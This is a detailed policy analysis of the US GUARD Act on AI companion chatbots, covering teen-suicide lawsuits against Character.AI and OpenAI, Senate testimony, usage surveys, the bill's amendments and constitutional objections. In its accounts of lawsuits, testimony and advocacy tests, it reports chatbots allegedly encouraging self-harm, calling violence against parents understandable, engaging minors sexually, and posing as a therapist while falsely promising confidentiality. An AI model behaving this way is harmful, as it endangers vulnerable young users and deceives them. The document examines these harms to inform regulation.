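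In December, members of Congress were already preparing for the new session, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Moran and two Democrats were forming a House caucus on AI safety. Senator Elissa Slotkin (Democrat, Michigan) wanted a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one Congress set up in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology. Newsweek also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety rules for AI. This broad agreement leaves open which department should test models and whether it should be able to block them.

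The testing bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. If Hawley and Blumenthal reintroduced it, they would have to start over in committee and ask Blackburn to sign on again. Blumenthal would then be in the majority and Hawley in the minority, as they were in 2023. Trump could still veto the bill if it passed.

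## The lawsuits, testimony and surveys behind the chatbot bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, a month after the testing bill. By then, parents had sued two chatbot companies over the deaths of their teenage sons, Reuters had revealed Meta's internal rules for chatbots, and a survey had found that most American teenagers had tried an AI companion.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

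Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to suicide in February 2024. That October she sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals such as therapists.

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida described her allegations in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), its order deciding which of her claims could proceed. She alleged that Sewell became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and had romantic and sexual conversations with the characters. She said one told him to stay loyal to it and not to entertain the romantic interests of other women. Garcia blamed the app's design, saying it did not confirm users' ages or let them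 exclude indecent content, and gave characters human mannerisms such as stuttering.

The chat records are the strongest evidence in the case because they show what the app told a 14-year-old, but they cannot show on their own why he died. According to the complaint, a therapist who did not know that Sewell used Character.AI diagnosed him with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. A jury would have had to decide whether the app caused his decline, he turned to it because he was already unwell, or both.

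The defendants argued that chatbot output is speech, which users have a First Amendment right to receive. They also argued that the app is a service and therefore falls outside product liability law. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead:

- **Speech:** Character Technologies could rely on its users' First Amendment rights, but Conway was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech.
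- **Product liability:** The app was a product as far as Garcia's claims concerned defects in its design. Claims about the ideas or expressions in it did not qualify, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* noted.
- **Google:** Garcia had alleged enough to claim that Google aided and abetted the harm. She said it had supplied essential computing services and knew from its own research that the underlying technology was dangerous.
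- **Emotional distress:** Conway dismissed the claim that the defendants had inflicted it intentionally, Legal Newsline reported.

A judge must accept a plaintiff's factual allegations as true at this stage, so Conway did not decide whether Garcia's account was correct.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's suit and four others, Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The terms were secret, according to Dawn. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. A settlement is not an admission of fault. Conway never returned to the question of speech, and no court will now decide it in Garcia's case.

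### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his death, according to their lawyers' announcement, the Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025).

The Raines are suing OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They argue that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If they can prove this, it would support the negligence claim by showing that a safeguard was available.

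On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. It formally answered the suit in November, after the senators had introduced their bill. It denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death, argued that he had broken its terms of use, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both sides could be right about the messages, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and still give dangerous answers later in the conversation.

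The Raine case involves ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, whereas Character.AI was built around role-play. The case therefore supports a ban on AI companions only if the law's definition covers assistants that behave like companions.

The case is still at an early stage. On 30 January 2026 a judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', to be coordinated (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). He paused them until a trial judge could take over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By late July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected 50 or more. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

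State governments have also begun to sue. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of their claims resemble those that states had just settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media.

### Meta's chatbot rules and Hawley's inquiry

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day Hawley opened an inquiry and wrote to Mark Zuckerberg asking for every version of the rules and the names of the people responsible for them.

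Meta's document is strong evidence of the company's standards because Meta wrote it and nobody disputes its authenticity. It does not show how many children had romantic conversations with chatbots or how those conversations affected them. But it weakens the argument that harmful conversations happen only when a chatbot malfunctions, since Meta's staff had written that romantic talk with a child was acceptable.

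In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began its own investigation of seven chatbot providers, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI. Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the agency wanted to know how the companies built, tested and made money from their systems.

### The hearing of 16 September 2025

Hawley's crime subcommittee heard from three parents and two experts. Blumenthal, Durbin, Blackburn, Klobuchar, Welch and Katie Britt (Republican, Alabama) also attended, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). Hawley said he had invited the companies and had asked Zuckerberg directly to come or send someone, but no company took part.

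A mother from Texas, testifying as Jane Doe, said that within months of downloading Character.AI, her son began having panic attacks, harming himself and becoming violent. By the time she testified, he was living in a residential treatment centre. She said chatbots had encouraged him to hurt himself and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time.

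When she sued, the company insisted on private arbitration under terms her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Those terms also limited its liability to $100. She said the company then refused to take part in the arbitration. The data bill's limits on arbitration clauses would not help in a case like hers, because they apply only to claims over the misuse of data.

Jane Doe asked Congress for safety testing and independent certification of AI products before release, and for families' right to go to court. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, had a longer list:

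- protect state product liability and consumer protection law
- prohibit chatbots from producing "romantic or sensual" output for children
- require age checks, safety testing and procedures for users in crisis
- stop companies from using trade secrecy to keep parents from their children's data
- make clear that the First Amendment does not protect child exploitation through AI products
- continue investigating the industry

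She made the request about data because Character Technologies had claimed Sewell's last messages as confidential trade secrets, so her lawyers could read them but she could not. The ban on romantic output she requested was narrower than what the senators later proposed, since it would still let children use other kinds of companion.

Matthew Raine testified that ChatGPT had changed his son's behaviour and thinking within months. The expert witnesses were Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, and Mitchell Prinstein, chief of psychology at the American Psychological Association. All five witnesses called for some form of safety testing and were open to age checks, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

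The parents testified under oath about changes they had seen at home, which makes them good witnesses to what happened and when. But they could not rule out other causes, and all three were suing the companies. Hawley also called no families whose children had used chatbots without trouble.

Soon afterwards Hawley circulated a draft of the GUARD Act. A source told Axios (*Hawley circulating draft AI chatbot bill*) that the draft was based on the idea that measures focused on harm to children could "go the distance".

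### How many teenagers use AI companions

When the sponsors introduced the bill, Hawley said that more than 70% of American children "are now using these AI products", and Chris Murphy said that nearly 70% of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. Both statistics appear in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025).

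The likely source is a spring 2025 Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It covered digital friends or characters designed for personal conversation, rather than assistants that mainly answer questions.

| Finding | Share of teenagers |
|---|---|
| Had used an AI companion at least once | 72% |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% |
| Had used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% |

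Hawley's figure is for teenagers who had ever tried a companion, and the survey did not cover younger children. The evidence supports Murphy's claim less well, because only a third of the teenagers had used companions socially, and some of them were practising conversation or role-playing, which need not replace a friend.

Even the 72% may depend on how teenagers understood the question. A Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 teenagers that autumn found that 64% used chatbots of any kind and 9% used Character.AI. The figures differ partly because Pew asked about current use rather than any past use, but some teenagers in the first survey may also have counted a general assistant such as ChatGPT as a companion.

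Evidence about younger children is thinner. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Prinstein (2025) told the subcommittee that 10% to 20% of children under 13 use generative AI on their devices, despite age limits and parental controls. That estimate comes from an unpublished manuscript and covers generative AI in general, not just chatbots.

### Whether companions cause harm

Garcia cited a 2025 report by two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative. Their adult researchers used the companion app Character.AI through accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. The researchers were looking for problems, so an ordinary teenager might encounter fewer.

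In another test, by the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, a Character.AI chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay private. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) takes the example from a court filing by state attorneys general. The example shows that a character could make a false promise, and a regulator could act on that promise without proving psychological harm.

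Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, told senators that companies' terms of service create significant legal uncertainty for independent testers.

The senators treated it as settled that chatbots cause harm. Blumenthal accused companies of looking away when their products "cause sexual abuse" or coerce children into self-harm or suicide. At the hearing, Prinstein said the evidence was clear that "real kids are being harmed" (quoted by the campaign group Tech Oversight, 2025).

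His written testimony was more careful. He acknowledged that technology was moving faster than research and that several of the papers he cited were preprints or preliminary. He argued that Congress should act anyway, because decades of research show that children develop through relationships with other people. That research gives reason to expect harm from companions that displace those relationships, but it does not measure how often this happens or how serious the effect is.

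A one-time survey cannot settle this either. If lonely teenagers are more likely to seek out companion chatbots, users will be lonelier than non-users even if the chatbots have no effect or help a little. Researchers would need to follow the same teenagers over time, starting before they used the chatbots. Suicide is also rare enough that even a large study might not detect a change in risk.

There is some evidence of benefit. In the Common Sense Media survey, about four in ten companion users said they had applied social skills they had practised with a chatbot in real life. These are teenagers' own reports, so they have the same weakness as parents' reports of harm. Prinstein mentioned possible benefits of AI in healthcare and, if companies design it with children in mind, in early learning.

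In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) rejected the "addiction" narrative and asked for more research. But Ambrose accepted that recent child suicides and other violence showed a clear need for effective regulation. The dispute is therefore mainly over whether the evidence justifies a ban for all minors. The evidence better supports narrower rules against sexual conversations with children, false claims to be a licensed therapist and encouragement of self-harm, because lawmakers can forbid those without knowing the average effect of companion chatbots.

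### What companies changed on their own

Hours before the September hearing, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens", as quoted in WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* (2025). Later that month the company introduced parental controls for ChatGPT. In January 2026 Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

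Character.AI made the largest change. On 29 October 2025, the day after Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, limit them to two hours a day until then, and add new age checks. Under pressure from lawsuits, regulators and Congress, the company had adopted much of what the senators wanted, but no law required it to keep the policy.

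### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and sought to sell or license substantially all its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company had large legal fees but also spent more on running the app than it earned. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that lawsuits alone can close a chatbot company, or that the limits on minors ruined this one.

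Character.AI held account information and chat logs from about 21 million users, at least 2.1 million of them minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that a $10 million deal then on offer put no privacy limits on the buyer.

The company announced a different result on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, brand and AI models with a bid of more than $32 million and planned to keep the service running. Disney won a licence to some of the intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The new owner would receive adult users' data, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. The bankruptcy court was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

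Garcia testified that the company had used children's private conversations to train its models, and Jones argued that the court should pause the sale until it knew how the company had built the models. If Garcia is right, the buyer would still acquire models trained on those conversations even if the sale left out minors' accounts.

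## What the GUARD Act would require and how it was amended

The GUARD Act would require every company that offers AI companions to the public to check that their users are adults and shut out anyone under 18. Character.AI has a similar rule against open-ended chat for minors, but a new owner could drop it. The bill would also require every chatbot to identify itself as AI. It would create two crimes for companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexual conversations or push them towards suicide or violence.

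### The two versions of the bill

*GUARD Act* (2025), on the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor, has the text that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025. On 30 April 2026, the Senate Judiciary Committee replaced all of it with a substitute amendment and unanimously approved the amended bill, according to the committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026).

Hawley wrote the new text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The committee formally reported the bill on 11 May as the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026). The reported version differs from Hawley's amendment only in punctuation, minor wording and one corrected cross-reference. That cross-reference, in the rule on hiring outside firms for age checks, had wrongly pointed to the step where a company classifies a new user as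 a minor or an adult.

Some press coverage mixed up the two versions. After the committee vote, the education news site K-12 Dive still reported the original terms, which were fines of up to $100,000 and age checks for all chatbot users. The House companion bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026), keeps those terms because it uses the Senate bill's original wording. Blake Moore (Republican, Utah) and Valerie Foushee (Democrat, North Carolina) introduced it on the day of the vote. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before either version could become law.

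| Subject | As introduced, October 2025 | As reported, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an account and an age check | Users of any chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| What makes a chatbot a companion | Human-like responses, plus a design that encourages or facilitates simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Behaviour that simulates a relationship or emotional interaction, for example by showing affection or playing a lasting character |
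| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual-content offence | Offering a chatbot that poses a risk of soliciting minors | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in sexual conduct or presents it to them erotically |
| Self-harm and violence offence | Covers encouragement, promotion and coercion of users of any age | Covers soliciting, inducing and coercing minors |
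| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |
| US attorney general's powers | Subpoenas, and any regulations needed to carry out the bill | No subpoena power, and no regulations that go beyond the bill's express requirements |

Hawley told the committee that the bill was "very modest" and that its sponsors "could've gone a lot broader", according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The first version was much broader, mainly because of its age checks. It would have let a 13-year-old use a homework assistant only after she proved her age, which a child without suitable identification might not have been able to do. Under the reported version, she would need no age check unless the assistant counted as a companion.

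### Accounts and age checks

Everyone who uses a companion would need an account. The company would have to check ages at three points:

- **When the law takes effect:** 180 days after enactment, the company would have to freeze every existing companion account. It could restore an account only after verifying that the user is an adult.
- **When someone opens a new account:** the company would have to verify the user's age before letting them in.
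- **From time to time after that:** the company would have to repeat the check, but the bill sets no interval.

The bill makes no exception to the freeze for accounts that a company has already checked. A company with good records might be able to restore those accounts quickly by reusing the earlier checks.

The reported version lists these acceptable proofs of age:

- a government-issued ID, or another form of identification backed by authentic documents
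- a bank or credit card account, if the bank took the customer's age from such identification
- an account for a phone's or computer's operating system, on the same condition
- an app store account, on the same condition
- any other commercially reasonable method that can determine whether the user is an adult

Any method would have to establish with "reasonable certainty" that the user is an adult. A company could not rely only on a tick box or a date of birth that the user types in. It also could not assume that someone is an adult because they share a device or IP address with one.

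The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that these methods are still tied to a user's real-world identity. That is true of the first four, but the fifth might allow software that estimates age from a face. Software that often mistook 17-year-olds for adults, however, would hardly give reasonable certainty.

The original bill named only government ID as a method of verifying age and covered other methods in a general clause. It also required companies to use all their methods on every user, so a company that accepted both ID cards and face scans would have had to demand both from everyone. Under the amended bill, the company could let users choose.

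Companies could collect only the data they need to verify that a user is an adult or to comply with the law. They would have to encrypt it when they send it and delete it once they no longer reasonably need it for those purposes. As EFF noted about the original bill, a company that must repeat checks has to either keep the sensitive data or collect it again.

The bill would let a company hire an outside firm to check ages, although the company would remain responsible for any failure. But neither the company nor the firm could transfer age-verification data to "any other entity". Read literally, this rule would stop the company from forwarding a customer's ID to the firm it had hired. The firm could collect the ID itself and tell the company only whether the customer had passed, but the bill does not make clear whether that answer also counts as protected data. The committee also added a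 ban on hiring age-check firms closely tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

If the age check found that a user was under 18, the company would have to block them from all its AI companions. The rule would be the same for a 7-year-old and a 17-year-old, and parents could not give permission.

The ban applies only to users whom the company's age check identifies as minors. If a 16-year-old got past a reasonable process with his brother's ID, the company would not have broken the ban. A company that skipped the check would still violate the separate duty to verify ages.

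### What chatbots would have to tell users

The rules on notices cover every publicly available chatbot and users of all ages. In October, Senator Josh Hawley's office described them as requirements for AI companions, but the original text already applied them to all chatbots. The office corrected the description in its summary of the amended bill, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026).

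A chatbot would have to begin each conversation with a clear notice that it is an AI system and not a human being. It would also have to notify users that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services, and that they should consult a licensed professional for such advice. Both notices would be required whatever the topic of the conversation.

The second notice must also reappear at "reasonably regular intervals", but the first no longer has to, because the committee removed the 30-minute reminder. In a three-hour conversation, a user might therefore read several times that the chatbot is not a lawyer but only once that it is not a person. This is an odd result for a bill about emotional attachment, because users seem most likely to forget that they are talking to a chatbot during a long conversation.

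The bill would also bar chatbots from presenting themselves, directly or indirectly, as licensed therapists, doctors, lawyers or other professionals. This would cover the Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist. The rule has no exception for fiction, so a chatbot playing a doctor in an adult's hospital drama role-play might break it.

Companies would also have to program a chatbot so that it "does not claim to be a human being or otherwise respond deceptively" when a user asks whether it is human. If the condition about the user's question applies to the whole rule, a chatbot playing a fictional detective could stay in character until a user asks whether it is human. If the condition applies only to responding deceptively, the chatbot could never claim to be human, even in a story an adult had requested.

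### The two new offences

Both offences would go into the federal criminal code and apply to all chatbots, including general assistants. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company knew what its chatbot was doing or showed reckless disregard, which roughly means ignoring a serious risk it knew about. The only punishment would be a fine of up to $250,000 per offence.

The first offence is to offer a chatbot that engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, describes or simulates such conduct to them erotically, or gives them certain erotic material. The committee added the word "erotically", which presumably protects a factual answer to a teenager's question about contraception.

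The committee also changed the point at which a company commits the offence. Suppose a company's testers, posing as teenagers, find that one conversation in 10,000 becomes sexually explicit, and the company releases the chatbot anyway. Under the original bill, the release could have been a crime because the company knew of a risk that the chatbot would solicit minors. Under the reported version, prosecutors would probably need evidence that the chatbot had done this with actual minors. The original bill could have punished a company before any child was harmed, but it would also have exposed developers to prosecution over risks they could reduce but not eliminate.

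Romantic conversation that is not sexually explicit would probably not be a crime under either version. The romantic conversations with children that Meta's internal rules had allowed would therefore mostly fall under the companion ban instead.

The second offence is to offer a chatbot that solicits, induces or coerces minors to kill or injure themselves, or to commit homicide or other imminent unlawful violence. The committee dropped two verbs from the original, "encourages" and "promotes". This could decide a case like that of the Raines, who accuse ChatGPT of encouraging their son's suicide, because under the amended bill prosecutors would have to show that the chatbot solicited, induced or coerced it. Jane Doe testified that her son's chatbot called killing one's parents understandable, which might not meet that test either.

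The original offence also protected adults, but the reported version does not. For example, a company whose chatbot drove a 19-year-old to suicide could have committed the offence only under the original version.

The committee also narrowed who could be prosecuted. The original offences covered anyone who designed, developed or offered a dangerous chatbot, while those in the reported bill cover only those who make one publicly available. A company that built a model for someone else's companion app would face a much lower risk of prosecution.

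### Enforcement and state law

The US attorney general could sue a company that broke the companion ban or the rules on accounts, age checks or notices. A court could order the company to comply, compensate people and pay a civil penalty of up to $250,000 for each violation.

The bill does not define what counts as one violation. If a company let 1,000 people use a companion without checking their ages and each person counted as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $250 million, which would ruin many companies. If the missing age check counted as one violation, the maximum would be $250,000, which would be trivial for a large company.

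State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents, but only for an injunction. EFF overstated the states' role when it wrote that both federal and state officials would enforce the fines. Parents would get no new right to sue, whereas the data bill would give one to the people whose data it protects.

The reported version removed the attorney general's subpoena power, which would make investigations harder. The original bill would have let the attorney general demand internal documents and testimony before deciding whether to sue. Without that power, the Justice Department would have to rely on other laws, complaints, whistleblowers or public evidence until a lawsuit entitled it to the company's records.

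The attorney general could still write regulations, but the regulations could not add requirements that the bill does not expressly authorise. For example, a regulation probably could not bring back the 30-minute reminder. It is less clear whether one could require repeat age checks every year, because the bill requires repeat checks but does not say how often.

The GUARD Act would preserve state laws that are "at least as protective" of chatbot users as the federal law. It does not expressly override weaker state laws, so companies might also have to follow those unless they conflicted with the federal one. Washington State passed a law in March 2026 that regulates AI companions for minors without banning them. According to K-12 Dive, companies there must tell minors that a companion is not human and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content and prolonged emotional relationships.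 A company that barred all minors could comply with both laws. Courts might struggle to compare the federal bill with a state law that was stricter on some points and looser on others.

### Three products under both definitions

To count as a companion under the bill, a product must be a chatbot, meaning software that accepts open-ended input and gives adaptive responses that are not fully predetermined. The original definition also mentioned "new expressive content", which companies might have quoted to argue that the bill regulates speech. Both versions exclude software whose responses "are limited to contextualized replies" and that cannot respond to topics outside a narrow purpose.

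The original test for a companion asked what the product's maker had designed it to encourage or facilitate. The new one looks at how the chatbot behaves. It must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" with the user, and it must also do at least one of the following:

- persistently respond in ways that suggest affection for the user or attachment to them
- engage in "interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user"
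- present a lasting identity or character and hold itself out as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity

For example, a 15-year-old might use a role-play app to talk every day to a pirate captain who remembers their adventures and calls him a friend. The captain is a companion under both versions of the bill, because the app's maker designed it to simulate friendship and the captain is a lasting fictional character who shows attachment to the boy. The company would have to block him from using it.

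A detective game in which players question invented suspects is harder to classify. It is designed to simulate interaction between people, so the original definition probably covered it. The suspects count as fictional characters under the new definition, but a few rounds of questions may not amount to a relationship or an emotional interaction. EFF gave the example of a parent on military deployment who sets up a persistent AI storyteller for a young child. A storyteller with a name, a memory and a nightly routine is more likely than the suspects to count as a companion.

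A 16-year-old who uses an assistant for homework might start telling it each evening how lonely she feels. Under the original test, the company could have argued that it designed the assistant to answer questions and draft text. But the test required only that the design "facilitate" emotional interaction, and EFF argued that this would easily cover ChatGPT.

The company's intentions no longer matter under the new test. The girl is making emotional disclosures and the assistant engages with them when it answers, so the result depends on whether it simulates a relationship or an emotional interaction. It probably does if it remembers her troubles, asks about them the next evening and professes to care about her, but probably doesn't if it gives short practical advice and suggests a school counsellor.

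The bill's text exempts no product by name or type, and a general assistant could count as a companion if it behaved like one. Medill News Service, a student news service at Northwestern University, nevertheless reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots like ChatGPT.

A shop's help bot that can discuss only orders and returns is probably not a chatbot under either version of the bill, so none of the rules would apply. But many shops could build their bots on general-purpose models, and a bot that will also write a poem on request falls outside this exception. Under the original bill, customers would have needed an account and proof of age to ask such a bot about a parcel. Under the amended bill, the shop would only have to provide the notices and avoid the two offences, as long as its bot was not a companion.

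EFF warned that attempts at empathy might make a customer service bot a companion. An example would be a bot that says it is sorry when a customer writes that her mother's funeral is tomorrow and her black dress has not arrived. One sympathetic reply does not simulate a sustained relationship, so the bot seems unlikely to count as a companion, but the bill's wording does not rule it out.

### Where the new wording stays unclear

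The shop's case depends partly on whether "sustained" describes only the relationship or also the emotional interaction. If it describes both, a single exchange about a late dress cannot be enough, but if it describes only the relationship, one emotional exchange might be. Repeating "sustained" before "emotional interaction" would remove the doubt.

The phrase "interactions involving emotional disclosures" is a bigger problem because the bill does not define an emotional disclosure. Telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts must count, but a student complaining about a bad mark or saying they are nervous before an exam might count too. Since users decide what to disclose, a company could not tell from its product's design alone whether the product met this part of the definition, and it might have to examine people's private conversations to find out.

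The bill's definition of a companion applies to a whole chatbot rather than to individual conversations, but the bill does not specify how many users would have to confide in a chatbot for it to qualify. If a small share of an assistant's users had emotional conversations with it, the company might have to check every user's age and block minors from using it even for homework help. A court might instead consider how the assistant usually behaves, but the bill does not require this.

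Companies could reduce the risk by having their assistants respond less warmly to anyone they had not verified as an adult. This might prevent some unhealthy attachments, which is the bill's purpose. But a distressed teenager might also get a colder or shorter answer when a patient one would help. The definition has no exception for crisis support.

The bill also leaves "social entity" undefined. Many general assistants have a fixed name and personality, which could count as a lasting identity. An assistant that calls itself an AI system is not obviously claiming to be a sentient being or a fictional character, but a company could not rule out that a court would consider it a social entity.

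Hawley said at the committee meeting that the bill would not affect schools' use of chatbots for education, K-12 Dive reported. The bill has no exemption for educational use, unlike state laws passed in Washington and Oregon in 2026. Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told the site that tutoring chatbots with a persona could fall into a "gray area" under bills of this kind. The reported version covers only chatbots "publicly available to end consumers", which may exclude a tutor that a school provides only to its own pupils. If the same tutor were sold to families, its friendly character could make it a companion under the bill, in which case children could not use it at home.

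## Objections to the GUARD Act and its progress in the Senate

The GUARD Act's two main critics are EFF and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that published Ambrose's report. EFF's harshest criticism was of the bill as introduced. In May 2026 it accepted that the Judiciary Committee's substitute was narrower but still opposed the bill. ITIF criticised the amended bill in June. Both groups agree that children need protection from some chatbots but object to the bill's method.

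Supporters argue that Congress has to act before more children are hurt. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, blamed "dangerously designed products" for addiction, suicide and violence, and urged the full Senate to move quickly. Senator Chris Coons, a cosponsor, warned that AI was developing so fast that Congress had little time to rein it in, Duball reported.

### Free speech and the rights of minors

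EFF argued that teenagers need to be able to explore their identities and get answers "free from shame or stigma". The substitute partly meets this objection, because it would let a teenager ask an ordinary chatbot an embarrassing question without an account or an age check. It would still bar her from asking an AI companion, even if nothing in the conversation was sexual or dangerous.

The companion ban is the part of the bill most open to challenge, because the First Amendment protects minors as well as adults. ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* argues that the ban is unlikely to survive in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. A content-neutral law applies regardless of what the speaker says, like a nighttime limit on loudspeaker volume.

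A court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech at all, which Judge Conway declined to settle in Garcia's case. If it is, the result would depend heavily on which of two tests the court applied:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the usual test for a law that restricts speech because of its content. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Few laws pass.
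- **Intermediate scrutiny** is easier to satisfy. The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive measure.

### How far Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton reaches

In June 2025, the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny to a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* and upheld it by six votes to three. The law requires commercial websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. A trade association for the adult entertainment industry had challenged it.

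Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that a state may keep minors from material that is obscene from a minor's point of view. In his view, adults have a right to see much of this material but no right to avoid an age check, so the law burdened their speech only incidentally. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, would have applied strict scrutiny because the law made it harder for adults to reach protected speech based on that speech's content.

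This ruling helps the GUARD Act's supporters, since opponents can no longer argue that an ID check automatically triggers strict scrutiny because it burdens adults. It also gives some support to the Act's offence covering sexual conversations with minors. But the Texas law applies only to material that lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. The GUARD Act's offence has no such limit, so it might cover a chatbot that recited an explicit passage from a serious novel to a 17-year-old.

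The companion ban is harder to defend under *Paxton*. Texas restricted material that minors have no constitutional right to see, whereas the GUARD Act would also block harmless conversations, such as a 15-year-old talking to a pirate character about treasure. Opponents would rely on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011. The Court applied strict scrutiny and refused to recognise a new category of speech that the state could keep from children. It also found that the research showed at most a correlation between violent games and aggression. Evidence about the average effect of companions has a similar weakness. California's law let parents buy the games for their children, but the GUARD Act has no such exception.

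Supporters can answer that the ban resembles a rule on product design, because it regulates how a chatbot behaves and leaves every subject open for discussion. A minor could still talk about grief or politics with a chatbot that did not simulate a relationship. Supporters can also point out that Conway let Garcia's claims about design defects go ahead. But a court often could not tell whether a chatbot shows affection without looking at what it says. If chatbot output is speech, strict scrutiny therefore seems more likely than the less demanding test from *Paxton*, though no Supreme Court ruling settles the question for companions.

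Two provisions in the U.S. Senate's substitute text could matter in a constitutional challenge. One is a finding that protecting children from unaccountable AI companions is "a compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in strict scrutiny. Judges would give that finding some weight but would still examine the evidence and the alternatives. The committee also added a severability clause, so the notices and the two criminal offences could remain in force if a court struck down the companion ban.

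### Anonymity and the security of identity data

EFF argued that verifying someone's age requires a company to determine and record who they are, which could link every conversation to a real person. It warned that activists, undocumented immigrants, transgender people and survivors of abuse often avoid services that demand identification. EFF was writing about the original bill, which would have required every chatbot user to have a verified account. The substitute would let most adults keep using ordinary chatbots anonymously. However, a survivor of abuse who confides in an assistant might have to prove her age to continue if the assistant counts as a companion.

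A chatbot company could verify a user's age without learning who they are. It could check with the phone's operating system, which would report only whether the phone's owner is an adult. The bill requires an account but not a real name. However, the operating system's provider would still hold the identity record, and the bill does not require chatbot companies to use this more private method, so a company could insist on a passport scan instead.

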